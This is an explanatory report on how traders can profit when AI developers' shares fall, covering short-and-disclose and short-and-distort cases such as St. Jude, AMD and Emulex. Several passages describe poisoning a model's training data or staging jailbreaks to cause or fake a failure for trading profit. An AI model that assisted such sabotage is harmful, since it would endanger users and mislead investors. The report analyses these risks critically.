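# Financial incentives to sabotage or discredit AI developers

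## How people can profit when an AI company's value falls

People can use financial markets to bet that a company's value will fall. An AI developer, meaning a company that trains and releases AI models, can lose value for ordinary commercial reasons or because one of its models behaves badly in public. Anyone who has bet against the developer gains in either case, so some people have a financial interest in AI failures, and a few of them may be able to find, fake or cause one.

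Suppose a trader buys contracts on Monday that will gain value if an AI developer's shares fall. On Tuesday, a video circulates in which the developer's coding assistant gives a stranger another customer's passwords. The shares drop, and the trader sells the contracts for several times what they cost. The trader may be a security researcher who discovered the fault and filmed it, or the video may be fake. The trader may also have spent months planting the fault, or heard about it from a friend at the developer. Many other people who held the same contracts had never heard of the coding assistant and bought them because they thought the shares were too expensive, or because they owned a lot of shares and wanted insurance, but their brokerage statements would look the same as the trader's.

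### Instruments that pay when a price falls

The most direct bet is a short sale. A trader borrows shares, usually from a broker, sells them straight away, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender:

profit per share = sale price − repurchase price − costs

*An Introduction to Short Sales*, an investor guide from the US share market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the example of an investor who sells borrowed shares at $60 and buys them back at $40, making $20 a share before costs. If the price rises to $80 instead, the investor loses $20 a share, and the potential loss is unlimited because a share price can keep rising. The short seller also pays interest on the borrowed shares and owes the lender any dividends the company pays, so it is expensive to wait for a failure that may never come.

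A put option caps the loss. It is a contract that gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. The buyer pays a premium up front, and a standard American contract covers 100 shares:

profit at expiry = 100 × (the larger of strike − share price and zero, minus the premium per share)

The SEC's *An Introduction to Options* gives the example of a share trading at $72 and a put option with a strike price of $70 and a premium of $2.20 per share, so a contract for 100 shares costs $220. After two weeks the share has fallen by one sixth, to $60, and the buyer can sell the contract for $1,020, more than four times what it cost. If the share were instead at $60 on the option's last day, the contract would be worth slightly less, $1,000, because it would have no time left to run, and the profit would be 100 × (10 − 2.20) = $780. If the share ends above $70,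 the buyer loses only the $220.

A put option expires on a fixed date, so someone who believes that a developer's models are unsafe can be right and still lose the whole premium if the failure comes a month too late. Someone who can choose when to publish or trigger a flaw does not have this problem, so puts are worth more to that person than to an ordinary sceptic who pays the same price.

An inverse fund is an exchange-traded fund that aims to move each day in the opposite direction to a particular stock. Investors buy it like a share, without borrowing shares or opening an options account. GraniteShares (2026), a fund company, describes one that seeks −2 times the daily move of Anthropic's shares, so if the shares fall 10% in a day, the fund aims to rise 20%. Because the multiple applies to each day separately, compounding works against the holder over longer periods. *The "Jensen Effect"*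 (FitzGerald, 2026) gives the example of a stock that rises 10% and then falls 10%. The −2 times fund loses 20% and then gains 20%, which leaves 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of the original money. The holder loses 4% even though the stock has fallen 1% overall. Like a put, the fund suits someone who expects bad news on a particular day.

Crypto exchanges also offer perpetual futures, which are contracts on an asset's price with no expiry date. A trader who shorts one gains when the price falls, in proportion to the size of the position. One side of the market regularly pays the other a small fee, which keeps the contract's price near the asset's reference price. Traders put down only a fraction of the position's value as collateral, and the exchange closes the position once losses have used up the collateral. The contract requires a reference price but no shares, so an exchange can offer one on a company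 that has never listed.

*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) describes an event contract as a claim that pays a fixed sum if a named event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys a one-dollar contract for 62 cents gains 38 cents if the event happens and loses 62 cents if it does not. The price is a rough estimate of the event's probability, in this case 62%. A person who shorts an AI developer profits from a model's failure only if investors care enough for the share price to fall, while someone who buys an event contract on the failure profits even if the share price does not move.

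### Which AI developers people could bet against by December 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the most direct target. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing.

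Some ways to bet against Anthropic were available before its shares were, and others followed within days. *Hypercall launches 24/7 Anthropic-linked options market* (Lai, 2026) reported on 9 November that a platform built on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid was offering puts and calls tied to Anthropic (a call is the opposite of a put, a right to buy). Six American exchange operators introduced ordinary listed options on 23 November, according to *US venues to roll out Anthropic options* (Bulusu, 2026). By noon the next day, almost 500,000 contracts had been traded, according to *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026). At 100 shares a contract, that is about 50 million shares, or roughly a twentieth of the number Anthropic had sold. The figure includes bets on a recovery as well as bets on a fall, but it gives an idea of how much ordinary trading would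 surround one person's well-timed put.

Fund companies had prepared even earlier. Almost two weeks before the listing, Ehsan (2026), in *Wall Street Already Has 10 Leveraged Anthropic ETFs Lined Up*, counted ten leveraged Anthropic funds from five issuers, half of them designed to profit from a decline. Issuers tend to launch these products in matched pairs, so the number of inverse funds is weak evidence of pessimism. Tradr launched a pair on 23 November, charging a 1.49% annual fee on each fund (24/7 Wall St., *Tradr launches ANTT and ANTZ*, 2026), and GraniteShares followed two days later. Three days after the listing, a competing issuer, Leverage Shares by Themes, published a public guide titled *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (2026). By 25 November, according to the same company's *Options Now Available on ANUU, ANDD & ANSS* (2026), investors could also buy options on its inverse funds,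 which adds another form of leverage.

These announcements are marketing and establish only that the products exist. There is less evidence of demand. FitzGerald quotes Eric Balchunas, a fund analyst at Bloomberg, who had never before seen the short side of a single-stock fund attract more interest than the long side. An Investing.com article, *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*, also reported a rise in the number of shares that traders had sold short and not yet bought back. Neither observation has any evident connection to how Claude behaves. Balchunas tentatively attributed the interest in the short side to the return of Nvidia's chief executive to his job, which drew money towards other technology shares.

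SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, listed in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). Traders can short its shares too, but SpaceX also runs a large rocket-launch business, so an AI failure would affect its share price less. If the AI division made up a fifth of the company's value, a failure that wiped out a tenth of the division's value would lower the share price by 2%. The effect is usually even smaller for the big technology companies that train their own models, such as Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and for Chinese groups like Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All of them have been publicly traded for years. For a trader who expects a model to fail, shorting Anthropic would be a more direct bet than shorting any of these companies, because Anthropic sells little besides its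 models.

OpenAI had no listed shares in early December 2026, so nobody could short it through an ordinary broker or buy listed put options on its shares. The company said on 8 June that it had confidentially filed for a listing (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect the listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

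The remaining ways to profit are indirect. A trader can short Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, or buy event contracts about OpenAI. Crypto platforms could offer contracts on OpenAI's estimated value, as one did for Anthropic. *Leverage Shares prepares three Anthropic ETFs after Nasdaq debut* (Leverage Shares by Themes, 2026) describes the issuer's Nasdaq fund, which gives exposure to six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Shorting that fund would be a poor way to bet on a failure of ChatGPT. If OpenAI made up a sixth of the fund, a 12% fall in OpenAI's value would lower the fund by 2%, and perhaps not on the same day, since a private company has no continuous market price.

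### Four kinds of conduct

An AI failure is a model behaving in a harmful, embarrassing or unreliable way that its developer did not intend. Outsiders can cause one in several ways, including jailbreaks and data poisoning. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns unwanted behaviour.

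People who profit from a failure can be connected to it in four ways. The table illustrates each with the example of the coding assistant that reveals passwords.

| Conduct | Example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | A researcher discovers that the assistant reveals passwords, bets against the developer, then publishes the evidence | Short-and-disclose |
| Inventing or exaggerating a flaw | A trader places the bet, then publishes a faked video, or presents a fault seen once in a million sessions as routine | Short-and-distort |
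| Causing a failure | A trader places the bet, then poisons the training data so that the assistant starts to reveal passwords | Sabotage for trading profit; the result is an induced failure |
| Learning of a failure early | A contractor reads about the fault in the developer's internal log and places the bet before the announcement | Trading on material nonpublic information, meaning unpublished facts that a reasonable investor would think important |

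An older classification in economics divides price manipulation into three categories, which only partly match these four. It comes from *Stock Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) and is described in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017). Information-based manipulation means releasing false or misleading information. Trade-based manipulation uses only buying and selling: a trader places large orders, and others move the price because they suspect that the trader knows something. Action-based manipulation changes the value of the asset itself. Allen and Gale's example is the American Steel and Wire Company, whose managers sold its shares short and then announced that they were closing its mills. When the price fell, they bought the shares back and reopened the mills. A cruder example, from Macey and Enriques, is a short seller who burns down a company's inventory.

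Inventing a flaw is information-based manipulation, and causing one is action-based. Trade-based manipulation has no counterpart in the table because it requires no AI failure, real or alleged. Finding a flaw and learning of one early also fall outside the scheme, because manipulation, as Pirrong defines it, distorts a price, whereas trading on true private information moves the price closer to what the asset is worth. If the assistant really does reveal passwords, the researcher's report and the contractor's trades both help correct a share price that was too high. The objection to the contractor's trades is that the information belonged to the employer. Macey and Enriques explain that American insider-trading law takes the same approach, basing liability on the breach of a duty of trust rather than on unfairness to the other side of the trade.

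Causing a failure does not fit Pirrong's definition neatly. When the steel managers closed their mills for show, the low price misled people into selling. But a trader who successfully poisons a model actually makes the developer less valuable, so the lower share price afterwards is accurate. The harm is to the model and the people who rely on it, which is a reason to treat sabotage as more than a problem of market integrity.

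Jailbreaks can also be hard to classify as either induced failures or exaggeration. Suppose a trader spends a week coaxing a chatbot into giving instructions for a poison, then publishes only the final answer, as though an ordinary user had received it. This looks like an induced failure because the output is genuine and the trader caused it, but the model has not changed. The shares move because of the false impression that the answer came easily, which makes the conduct closer to exaggeration. Publishing the whole conversation would have been an honest report of a weakness. To classify such a case, an investigator needs the full record of what the trader typed, not just the published answer.

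Macey and Enriques call action-based manipulation, which includes sabotage, "virtually unheard of" in securities markets, because a single trader can almost never do enough damage to change the fundamentals of a large public company. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, collected 142 cases from SEC litigation between 1990 and 2001, and in the vast majority the manipulators were trying to push a price up. Aggarwal and Wu suggest that restrictions on short selling made it harder to push prices down. Their sample contains only people the SEC caught, mostly in small and thinly traded stocks, so it is weak evidence about a company worth over a trillion dollars with listed puts and several inverse funds. Macey and Enriques's argument about company size is stronger, but it assumes that damage stays local, as it does in a warehouse fire. An AI developer serves most of its customers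 with copies of the same few models, so a fault in one model can affect all the customers who use it at once.

Competitors can gain from a developer's failure without making any trades. A business that loses confidence in one coding assistant will probably buy another, which brings revenue to the rival that sells it. The rival may also find it easier to hire or raise money. However, customers and investors may see one model's failure as a warning about every model, which would hurt the rival too. If the rival stands to benefit and has listed shares, a trader can bet on the failure by buying those shares, without trading the failed developer's. An investigator who looked only for bets against the failed developer would miss that trade.

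## Finding a real flaw and betting against the company before publishing it

Short-and-disclose works only if the short seller bets before the damaging facts are public, because the price can fall within minutes of publication. Short sellers have long used the method against companies with dishonest accounts. In 2016 a security firm and a hedge fund tried it with flaws in heart implants. In 2018 two other firms separately published attacks on the chipmaker AMD within the same hour. The flaws were real in both cases, but only the heart implant company's shares fell much.

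### St. Jude Medical, 2016

St. Jude Medical made pacemakers, which use small electrical pulses to keep the heart beating at a suitable rate, and implantable defibrillators, which deliver a much stronger shock when the heart stops pumping properly. Many patients had a bedside transmitter called Merlin@home, which read the implant by radio and sent the data to their doctors.

MedSec, a healthcare security start-up, compared the implants of the major manufacturers, using transmitters it often bought second-hand online. When it had nearly finished, it approached Muddy Waters, a hedge fund known for short selling. In its report of 25 August 2016, Muddy Waters disclosed its short position and said it had licensed MedSec's research, hired MedSec as a consultant and agreed to pay it an amount linked to the profits of the Muddy Waters funds. MedSec therefore stood to earn more if St. Jude's shares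 fell further.

The report described one attack that made an implant malfunction and another that drained its battery. According to Muddy Waters, both worked within about 50 feet, and "low level hackers" could apparently exploit the main weaknesses using a transmitter that cost no more than $35 on eBay. Muddy Waters saw a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would have to recall its implants and stop selling them for at least two years. These products had brought in 46% of the company's revenue in 2015. That figure included a third type of implant, for cardiac resynchronisation, which MedSec had not tested. Muddy Waters assumed these implants had similar flaws because they worked with the same transmitter. It disclosed the assumption, but the forecast at the top of the report covered all three types.

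Neither firm warned St. Jude. They argued that the company had left serious security holes open despite a government investigation in 2014, and that it might put profits before patients if they approached it privately. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also got hardly any notice. *MedSec/Muddy Waters & The Future Of IoT Security* (Peters, 2016) reports that a representative of the two firms thought they had emailed the report to the FDA the day before publication, but the FDA told Peters that it arrived on the morning of publication.

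St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% on 25 August and closed 5% down. By the time the company sued on 7 September, they were only 3% down, according to the Lincoln Daily News. Muddy Waters never said how much it made, but a fund that had shorted $10 million of the shares just before the report would have made about $500,000, before costs, by buying them back at that day's close, or about $300,000 by waiting until the company sued.

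Researchers at the University of Michigan soon questioned the evidence. Their leader, Kevin Fu, told Peters that the report was inconclusive, because the team could produce the reported conditions "without there being a security issue". St. Jude also denied that the attack had crashed its defibrillator. Muddy Waters' reply, *St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)* (2016), cited a video of an attack on a pacemaker. The fund also published a "credibility assessment" by a former CIA analyst, who found signs of deception throughout St. Jude's statement. Unlike the video, the assessment was not evidence about the devices themselves.

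Better evidence came that autumn in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, an account by a member of a team that the security company Bishop Fox assembled to check MedSec's work. Muddy Waters' lawyers had hired the team, so it was not independent, but it published its methods. After watching MedSec's demonstration, the team opened a second transmitter, connected a laptop, installed MedSec's software and sent shock commands to a defibrillator from several feet away. The whole process took less than three hours.

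The attack worked because the implants had a weak way of checking who was sending a command. Each command had to include a 24-bit code, which has about 16.8 million possible values. But the implants also accepted one fixed value, a "universal key", in place of the correct code, and anyone who obtained the software from a doctor's programming device could read that key. The normal method of calculating the code was also weak because it used 32-bit encryption keys, which the team broke in less than a second on a laptop. Keys of that type normally have at least 1,024 bits.

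The team had confirmed the shock commands, but the August report had focused on crashes and battery drain. Fu may therefore have been right that the August evidence was inconclusive, even though the implants were insecure. MedSec also had not shown how to take over patients' transmitters remotely, so an attack on thousands of people at once remained hypothetical.

In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that the transmitter was vulnerable, and St. Jude released a software update. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, judged in an advisory that an attacker would need high skill, which contradicted the talk of low-level hackers. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, noted that neither the recall nor the halt in sales had happened. In April the FDA alleged in a warning letter to Abbott Laboratories, which had bought St. Jude in January, that security failures had made some of the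 devices "adulterated" under federal law. The Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs* (2017) reports that nobody had documented a malicious attack of this kind.

A recall followed in August 2017, a year after the report. Mezher (2017), in *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*, explains that it was meant to install new firmware, the software built into a device. A second government notice, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), credits MedSec with identifying the flaws. MedSec and Muddy Waters were right that the devices were insecure, but Muddy Waters' forecast for St. Jude's business was badly wrong.

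Abbott inherited the lawsuit, which accused the two firms of spreading false information to manipulate the share price. The case was still ongoing in September 2017. Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices* reports that Abbott settled with Muddy Waters shortly before releasing a second patch. The settlement left the defamation claim without a verdict.

### AMD, 2018

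On 12 March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli security company, told AMD that it had found 13 flaws in AMD's processors and the chips that support them. It published the findings less than 24 hours later. Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018) gives 90 days as the usual minimum notice and reports that somebody had registered the web address amdflaws.com at least three weeks earlier. CTS Labs stated in its legal disclaimer that it might have "an economic interest" in the shares of the companies it wrote about.

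A little over half an hour after CTS Labs published, the short seller Viceroy Research released what it called an obituary for AMD, predicting that the company would file for bankruptcy and valuing its shares at $0.00. Viceroy's founder, Fraser Perring, told Motherboard that an anonymous source had sent Viceroy the CTS Labs report the week before, and that Viceroy had then shorted the stock. CTS Labs denied sending it, and Motherboard found no evidence that the two companies had worked together. SearchSecurity reports that CTS Labs had shared its findings with other researchers a week before publication, so they could have leaked in several ways.

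If Perring's account is accurate, CTS Labs found the flaws, and Viceroy learned of them early and then grossly exaggerated their significance. An investigator would have to judge the two companies separately, even though they published their reports on the same morning and used the same evidence.

CTS Labs had paid the security company Trail of Bits to check its work. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that the attack code worked on the tested hardware. However, every attack required administrator access, which already gives nearly full control of the computer. The flaws let such an attacker hide in a part of the chip that ordinary security software cannot inspect, and stay there after the owner reinstalled the operating system. Trail of Bits saw no immediate risk to most users. It had advised CTS Labs to disclose the flaws through a CERT, an organisation that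 coordinates the handling of security problems.

AMD confirmed the flaws on 20 March. *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (Cutress, 2018) reports that AMD promised firmware fixes within weeks and expected no loss of performance. AMD also cited Trail of Bits, the reviewer CTS Labs had hired, on how hard the flaws would be to exploit. In *CTS-Labs Response to AMD's Initial Assessment of Vulnerabilities*, CTS Labs accused AMD of playing down the problem and predicted that some fixes would take months.

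AMD's shares hardly moved. They had slipped from $11.51 to $11.40 when Motherboard checked, and Axios reports that they finished the day up. A trader who shorted $10 million of the shares at $11.51 and bought them back at $11.40 would have made about $96,000 before costs, but would have lost money by waiting for the close. AMD also told the authorities about unusual trading in its stock, according to MacSurfer's *AMD Confirms Chip Vulnerability, Says Report Overstated Risk*.

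### Why St. Jude's shares fell and AMD's did not

Justine Bone, MedSec's chief executive, listed what makes a flaw worth trading on in *The First Cyber Short* (Bone, 2017), a conference talk she gave a year after the St. Jude report. The company should earn much of its revenue from the faulty technology, and the flaw should be hard to fix and easy for investors to understand. It helps if a regulator can intervene and the company has a record of neglect. There should be more than one bug, and the attacks have to work reliably. Bone drew up the list after the St. Jude trade, so it fits that case, but it also helps to explain the AMD case.

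Both companies depended on the products in question, but the flaws differed in what an attacker needed and could do. The fear with St. Jude's devices was that a stranger could send an electric shock to someone's heart from across a room, which people can worry about without understanding encryption. AMD's flaws mattered only after an attacker had taken over the computer. AMD could fix them with a download, whereas Abbott had to ask hundreds of thousands of patients to talk to their doctors. St. Jude also answered to a regulator that could order products off the market.

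In January 2018, researchers had revealed worse flaws in Intel's processors than those reported in AMD's. Intel's shares fell 9% in a week but had recovered two weeks later, according to Motherboard. Investors who remembered that had a reason to keep their AMD shares, or to buy more if the price dipped.

Abbott had already agreed to buy St. Jude for about $85 a share, which complicates the comparison. The offer supported the share price as long as investors expected the deal to close, but they stood to lose that support if Abbott walked away. With only two cases and so many differences between them, it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most.

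### Does the bet pay for useful research?

The case for short-and-disclose has three premises: that it funds security research, punishes companies that neglect security, and gives investors information they need.

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the manufacturer about a flaw first and publishes after it has had time to fix it. Some manufacturers pay a reward, known as a bug bounty. Bone objects that the manufacturer then controls both the information and the payment, so it can pay little and do nothing about the flaw, and argues that a hedge fund gives researchers someone else to sell their findings to.

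But the fund pays for a fall in the share price, which is a poor measure of danger. A short seller could make millions from a frightening but harmless flaw at a listed company, and nothing from a lethal flaw in a device from a small private manufacturer, whose shares can't be shorted. The money therefore goes to research on a narrow set of companies. Bone acknowledges that even good research may not lead to a trade, so researchers do some of the work before they know whether anyone will pay.

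Larger rewards may also attract more hackers. Mitts and Talley (2018) argue in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* that companies would respond by spending more on defence, partly to be less tempting targets than other companies. If every company does this, they all pay more and none gains an advantage. This objection is stronger for companies that already protect their products well. It is weaker for a company like St. Jude, which, according to Muddy Waters, lacked basic protections that its competitors used, because the incentive is meant to make such companies spend more on security.

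Leaks are another problem. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes how Kannan and Telang, in 2005, compared a public coordinator with private firms that trade in information about flaws. The private firms had an incentive to leak what they knew, which could leave society worse off. A short seller received the CTS Labs report before AMD had heard about the flaws. That is the kind of outcome one would expect from such an incentive, though nobody has shown that anyone sold the report.

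### Does it punish neglect?

Publicity does seem to make companies act. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* also describes a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues, which found that vendors released patches sooner after public disclosure. Cesar Cerrudo, a researcher at the security company IOActive, told Peters that private reporting works less than half the time, though this was his impression from experience, not a measurement.

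This evidence supports publishing flaws, but it does not show that betting helps, because a researcher can publish without betting. Bone replies that one bug probably will not change how a company behaves, but investors who learn about it can. St. Jude's first software update came about four and a half months after the report. Nobody knows how long it would have taken after a private warning, because MedSec never gave one, although St. Jude had a programme for receiving such reports.

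Critics think the bet makes later cooperation harder. Josh Corman, who worked on medical device security at the Atlantic Council, told Peters that manufacturers, regulators and researchers had been making progress together and that damaged relationships would leave devices unsafe. Marie Moe, a security researcher who has a pacemaker, worried that companies would trust other researchers less. Bone could reply by pointing to Abbott's conduct. In May 2017 Muddy Waters published part of a settlement proposal that would have barred it from telling the FDA about security flaws in Abbott devices unless it received a subpoena. Even then, it would have had to warn Abbott and wait 14 days. Abbott objected that Muddy Waters had left out the next sentence, which said that Abbott did not seek to interfere with government inquiries. Even with that sentence, the clause would have given Abbott a great deal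 of control over what the FDA heard from Muddy Waters.

The bet also gives researchers a reason not to warn the company. If St. Jude had received 90 days' notice, it could have fixed the transmitter and announced the fix itself, and the shares might barely have moved. Fortune (2016) asked whether the strategy would lead to longer waits for patches. A researcher who plans to short a company's stock has to keep the flaw secret while building the position, so the company cannot work on a fix during that time.

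As a compromise, a researcher could warn the company privately, wait, and short its shares only if it does nothing. This would spare companies that respond while still penalizing those that ignore warnings. Traders would dislike it because it removes most of the profitable opportunities. It could also create legal trouble, since American law mostly tolerates trading on one's own research into a real flaw but may not do so when the researcher has accepted a duty of confidentiality.

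### Does it give investors accurate information?

People who bought St. Jude shares in early August 2016 may have paid too much, because they did not know that a stranger with a second-hand transmitter could send commands to the company's defibrillators. Mitts and Talley accept that trading on advance knowledge of a breach makes prices more accurate.

They add, however, that the person who exposes a flaw partly creates the harm. Hackers might not have noticed the flaw for years, but they will look for it once they know it exists. Some of the fall in the share price then reflects damage done by the announcement. One reply is that somebody else could have found the flaw and kept quiet about it. This is more convincing if the flaw was easy to find, as Muddy Waters itself argued St. Jude's was.

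Exaggeration is the more serious problem here. Muddy Waters forecast that St. Jude would lose nearly half of its revenue for about two years, and Viceroy forecast AMD's bankruptcy. Both forecasts were wrong in the direction that would have made the forecaster money. Bone argues that short sellers research thoroughly because they face unlimited losses and expect lawsuits. These risks give them a strong reason to make sure that a flaw is real, and in both cases it was. They have less reason to be careful when forecasting the flaw's consequences, because it is hard to prove that a forecast was dishonest and, as the Lincoln Daily News noted, St. Jude's opponents had strong free-speech defences. Investors should therefore trust a short report's technical findings more than its financial forecasts.

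### Harm to users before a fix

Even if all three premises were true, the practice might still put users at too much risk. Rosenzweig (2016), in *Monetizing Software Bugs*, points out that a flaw remains open while the company works on a fix, so everyone with a St. Jude device was at risk in the meantime. Muddy Waters had already addressed this concern by leaving out the technical details an attacker would need. That probably helped, but it also kept outsiders from checking the claims properly, and for weeks investors and patients had to choose between a short seller's word and the manufacturer's. Cerrudo complained that critics attacked MedSec for revealing too much and for revealing too little. Both criticisms had some force, because the details that let an outsider verify an attack also help someone carry it out.

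Fear of a flaw can also harm patients. A cardiologist who advised MedSec and sat on its board was telling patients to unplug their transmitters. Unplugging a transmitter prevented a radio attack from it, but also stopped the device from sending heart data to the patient's doctor. The FDA told people to keep using their devices. Replacing an implant would have meant surgery and a large bill. Peters cites a "fair price" for an insured American of $25,924 for a pacemaker and $64,278 for a defibrillator. Moe accused the firms of fearmongering for profit, and none of the patients she polled at a conference thought MedSec had acted ethically.

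Shorting a company's stock before disclosing a flaw is easiest to defend when the company has already ignored a private warning, the report contains enough detail for outsiders to check it, and users can protect themselves immediately. The St. Jude report did not fully meet any of these conditions, although the 2014 investigation gave MedSec some reason to distrust St. Jude.

### Using the method against an AI developer

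Short sellers already write about AI companies, but they usually criticize the business rather than the technology. In August 2024 Hindenburg Research, a short-selling firm that has since closed, accused iLearningEngines of faking most of its revenue with the help of an undisclosed related party. The company, which sold AI software for workplace training, denied the accusations and filed for bankruptcy that December. If the revenue was fake, the shares were worth very little however well the software worked, so Hindenburg did not need to show that the software gave wrong answers.

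No short seller's report published since the start of 2025 appears to be based mainly on how an AI model behaves. This is weak evidence about the future, because Anthropic, the most direct target, had been publicly traded for just over two weeks by early December 2026, and preparing a report could easily take longer than that. But AI models also differ from heart implants in ways that make a convincing report harder to write.

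A model's behaviour is partly random. The universal key worked on St. Jude's implants because of how their software checked commands, so another team could repeat the attack in an afternoon. A language model usually chooses each word with some randomness, so a coding assistant might reveal a password once and refuse the same request the next 999 times. If a failure has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent attempts is

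1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an AI assistant fails on one in a thousand attempts on average, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of filming at least one failure. A viewer who sees only the film cannot tell whether it took one attempt or 1,000. The developer also has difficulty checking the claim. If it repeats the request 300 times without a failure, it can be about 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. If the assistant handled a million similar requests a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures daily.

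To be useful, a short seller's report on a model would have to include the number of attempts, the exact inputs, the model version and the settings. Even then, the developer could change the model before anyone else ran the test. The Bishop Fox team could check MedSec's claims on a second transmitter, but outsiders can't get their own copy of a model that runs only on its developer's servers. If a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, outsiders can keep the original and repeat the test at any time.

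Many weaknesses also affect several developers at once. Hospitals that lost confidence in St. Jude could buy better-protected implants from competitors, but if the same jailbreak works on every leading model, customers gain nothing by switching, and investors have little reason to sell one developer's shares in particular. A short seller would have to run the same tests on rival models and show that the target's did worse. With that evidence, a trader could short the weaker developer and buy shares in a stronger one. If the two positions are equal in size, the trade earns the difference between the two stocks' returns, so it earns nothing if both fall 5%.

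Investors usually know already that chatbots invent facts and that people get around the safeguards, and developers publish many failures from their own tests. The share price should therefore reflect what investors expect these problems to cost. Another example will move the price only if investors conclude that failures are more frequent or more expensive than they had thought.

The most promising target for a short seller may therefore be a gap between what a developer tells customers and what its model does. Suppose a developer claims that its assistant reveals private data in no more than one of every 1,000 sensitive requests. A researcher makes 2,000 such requests and records 20 leaks, when the claim implies no more than about two. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the researcher may have chosen unusually difficult requests, and the developer would raise that objection. Such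 a report would resemble Hindenburg's more than MedSec's, because it would accuse the company of misdescribing its product.

AI developers can also make fixes faster. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can block a particular input within hours, and nobody has to visit a doctor, so the shares may recover before the trader has bought them back. But blocking one input does not remove the underlying weakness. A researcher who showed that small variations still worked after several attempted fixes would have a stronger case, since Bone's list favours problems that are hard to repair and companies with a record of neglect.

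Letting investors verify a flaw without helping attackers is harder for jailbreaks than it was for pacemakers. Attacking a St. Jude implant took a transmitter, custom software and a position near the patient, whereas a jailbreak may be a paragraph of text that anyone can copy. A short seller who publishes the jailbreak gives it to every would-be attacker. If the short seller withholds it, investors have to trust someone who profits if they panic. An outside tester could check the jailbreak before publication, as Trail of Bits did for CTS Labs, but anyone who sees it early could leak it or bet against the company themselves.

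## Spreading false or exaggerated claims of failure

Short-and-distort means betting against a company and then publishing false or misleading information about it. The trades can look just like those Muddy Waters made before its St. Jude report, so an investigator has to examine what the trader published and knew at the time.

Suppose a trader has shorted an AI developer and reports that its coding assistant leaks customers' passwords. The report is a distortion if the trader knows that the supposedly leaked passwords are made up, doesn't care whether they are, or leaves out a fact that would change what readers conclude. If the trader checked carefully but mistook made-up passwords for real ones, the report is an honest error. If the trader writes only that the developer is careless about security, that is an opinion, and readers can discount it. If the assistant really does leak passwords,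 the trader distorts nothing by calling the developer reckless on national television, even if this halves its share price.

American law makes a similar distinction. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023), a statement violates Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, only if it is a false or misleading statement of fact that matters to investors, and the speaker was at least reckless about whether it was true. Axios' *The U.S. government's case against short seller Andrew Left* (2024) notes that Americans have a broad constitutional right to say false things, but prosecutors argue that spreading them to profit from the market's reaction is fraud.

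### Emulex, 2000

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a Californian maker of data storage equipment, for between $72 and $92 each. The price then rose above $100, leaving him with a loss of nearly $100,000. Jakob had recently worked for Internet Wire, a press release distributor, and knew how to make a release look routine. He emailed Internet Wire a fake release in Emulex's name, in which he claimed that the chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating and that the company would restate its earnings.

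Internet Wire sent out the release on the morning of 25 August, and financial news services repeated it. Emulex's shares fell from about $104 to $43 in 16 minutes, cutting the company's value by more than $2 billion. Nasdaq then halted trading. Jakob closed his short position during the fall, then bought shares while they were cheap and sold them after the price recovered, making about $240,000 in total. The FBI arrested him within a week, and a judge later sentenced him to 44 months in prison.

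Jakob needed investors to believe the lie for only a few minutes, so it didn't matter that it was easy to disprove. The chief executive still had his job, and the shares recovered the same day.

### Ligand Pharmaceuticals, 2014

Gregory Lemelson, a hedge fund manager, mixed false statements into a much longer argument. He shorted Ligand Pharmaceuticals and then, between June and August 2014, published reports and gave interviews arguing that its shares were vastly overvalued. The SEC (2021) accused him of making false statements to push the price down. In November 2021 a Boston jury found that three of his statements were false or misleading.

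One false claim concerned Promacta, the drug that earned Ligand its largest royalties. According to the legal blog Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation (2023), Lemelson said in a radio interview that Ligand's investor relations representative had told him the drug was "going away". He had spoken to the representative the day before, but he gave a false account of the conversation.

The other two concerned Viking Therapeutics, a company that licensed drugs from Ligand. Lemelson claimed that Viking did not intend to conduct any preclinical studies or trials, and that nobody had audited its financial statements. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, compared these claims with Viking's filing, in which Viking had written that it would rely on third parties to conduct its studies. The filing contained some unaudited figures, but an accounting firm had audited the balance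 sheets for 2012 and 2013.

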